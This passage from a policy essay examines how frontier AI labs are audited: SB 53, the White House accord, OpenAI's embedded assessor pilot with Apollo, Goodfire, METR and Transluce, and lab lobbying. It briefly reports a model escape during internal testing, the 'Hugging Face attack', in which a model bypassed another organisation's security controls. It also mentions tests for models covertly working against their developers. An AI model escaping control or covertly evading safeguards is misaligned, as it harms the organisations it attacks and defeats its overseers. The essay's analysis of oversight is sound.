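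The objection supports requiring more than a redline, but it is a weak reason to require nothing. A regulator can test a lab's list, though not its justification, by picking twenty commitments from the old text, looking for each in the new one and asking about any loss the lab didn't list. The AI Office already receives the documents it would need. The lists would be manageable, since even the largest revision Zhu traced had fewer than 90 material changes. But they would cover only changes to the text, and checking conduct requires someone with access to the lab.

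### Proposals for auditing labs

SB 53 requires a lab to report the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess each new model. It does not require an audit, so a lab could lawfully report that no outside evaluators took part.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November, explains the thinking behind this. Labs hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify the labs' claims. The lead writer, Scott Singer, and twelve colleagues argue that this will produce evidence for better laws later. They also list what California still needs, including a stronger system of evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. A government would need evaluations and incident reports to verify labs'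 claims, so for now the law relies more on trust than on verification.

Few people are qualified to do this checking, and they often move between the organisations involved. Of the Carnegie report's writers and advisers, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives labs' incident reports. Another works for Transluce, a nonprofit that is now assessing OpenAI. The report discloses these affiliations, and they don't discredit it. But an auditor who might later want a job at a lab has a reason to be lenient with it. OpenAI's rules require its assessors to disclose conflicts and observe cooling-off periods, which should help.

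Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, wants evaluators to work inside labs. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer make a specific claim about safety. Evaluators with access to the developer's training, testing and deployment would then try to verify or falsify the claim and report publicly. Apollo warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the lab gives their findings little weight in its decisions.

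Auditors could use the same method to check promises. If Calder claimed that its testers had thirty days with each of the four models it released in a year, an auditor could compare the release dates with logs of when the testers' accounts were active. This would take an afternoon and would answer a question that can't be answered by comparing documents.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and strong internal controls. *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (CBS News) calls it a set of voluntary standards. A promise that is only morally binding carries no legal penalty.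 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Five of the six signers had already made promises to the White House in 2023, including a promise to have outside experts test their models. xAI had not, so its signature is a gain. The accord may also have indirect legal force. If Bonta's argument about OpenAI's public assurances succeeds in court, a signer that falsely told customers it was honouring the accord could face a similar case, regardless of the accord's own terms.

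### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman had made a more specific promise on 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators. He said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI set out what it wanted from assessors in four areas and seven principles. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that under one principle, OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

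| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
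| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests of alignment | It cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |

OpenAI chose the organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must also approve each member of the embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. During the six-week pilot, Transluce's staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, along with the models' unedited reasoning and many records from past training and testing. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

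Under these terms, OpenAI can't suppress Transluce's whole report, but it can influence what the public reads by reviewing the report before publication and requesting the removal of non-public information. The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious, because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. If Transluce's most worrying finding were about an unreleased model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not the public.

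Transluce and Apollo both secured the right to explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information but not the removal of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Outsiders can track these disclosures, and a long list of refusals would be evidence about OpenAI's priorities.

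Assessors' access to employees is narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees without OpenAI's prior approval contact Apollo's team, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Those employees could therefore warn Apollo about a problem only with OpenAI's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

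The programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which is plausible, but did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord came later and promised less, so OpenAI looks compliant when judged against it. He also thinks people should welcome the programme, since OpenAI chose credible partners and acted voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027, so OpenAI may still keep the pledge, though late.

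A newer complaint is that OpenAI narrowed the scope of an outside evaluation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would spend four months assessing models throughout training, testing and internal use. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". The work has two stages, so OpenAI could still widen access. If it doesn't, Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion.

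Outside evaluators can publish unwelcome findings when they have enough access. NPR cites a November report by METR on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own model development, which led to calls for new regulation. The four organisations at OpenAI are assessing its models, training and safeguards, but none has the job of checking whether the company follows its Preparedness Framework. Favourable reports from all four would therefore still leave most of its written promises unaudited.

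### Lobbying as evidence

A lab's position on legislation can reveal something about its priorities, because a law may force it to do what it says it would do anyway. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety tests of some models before release. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also did not support SB 53, a later California bill, until Newsom had signed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company lobbied against SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

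On 21 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI became the first major lab to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

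OpenAI may have changed its position out of self-interest. It had already begun to pay for this kind of monitoring, so a legal duty would add less to its costs than to those of smaller rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules could create a "moat" around established firms. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it warned Newsom that young companies, unlike large ones, often could not absorb the costs of regulation. OpenAI's request also drew attention to how capable its unreleased models were, and it came in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether any amendment could pass.

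But OpenAI also had new evidence. An escape of this kind was mostly hypothetical in 2025, and by August 2026 one had happened at OpenAI. The company's definition of a serious incident closely fits its own attack, so the rule it requested would have applied to its own most embarrassing failure. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a frequent critic, found its claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because many policymakers still don't realise that a model can be dangerous before release. Kimura thought the rules could both protect OpenAI from competition and be necessary.

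The request alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI gave up very little by making it. Its conduct on a bill that could pass would be better evidence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, and expects an opportunity in early 2027. Lobbying records and proposed amendments would then show whether the company defended the pause mechanism once it might apply to OpenAI's own models.
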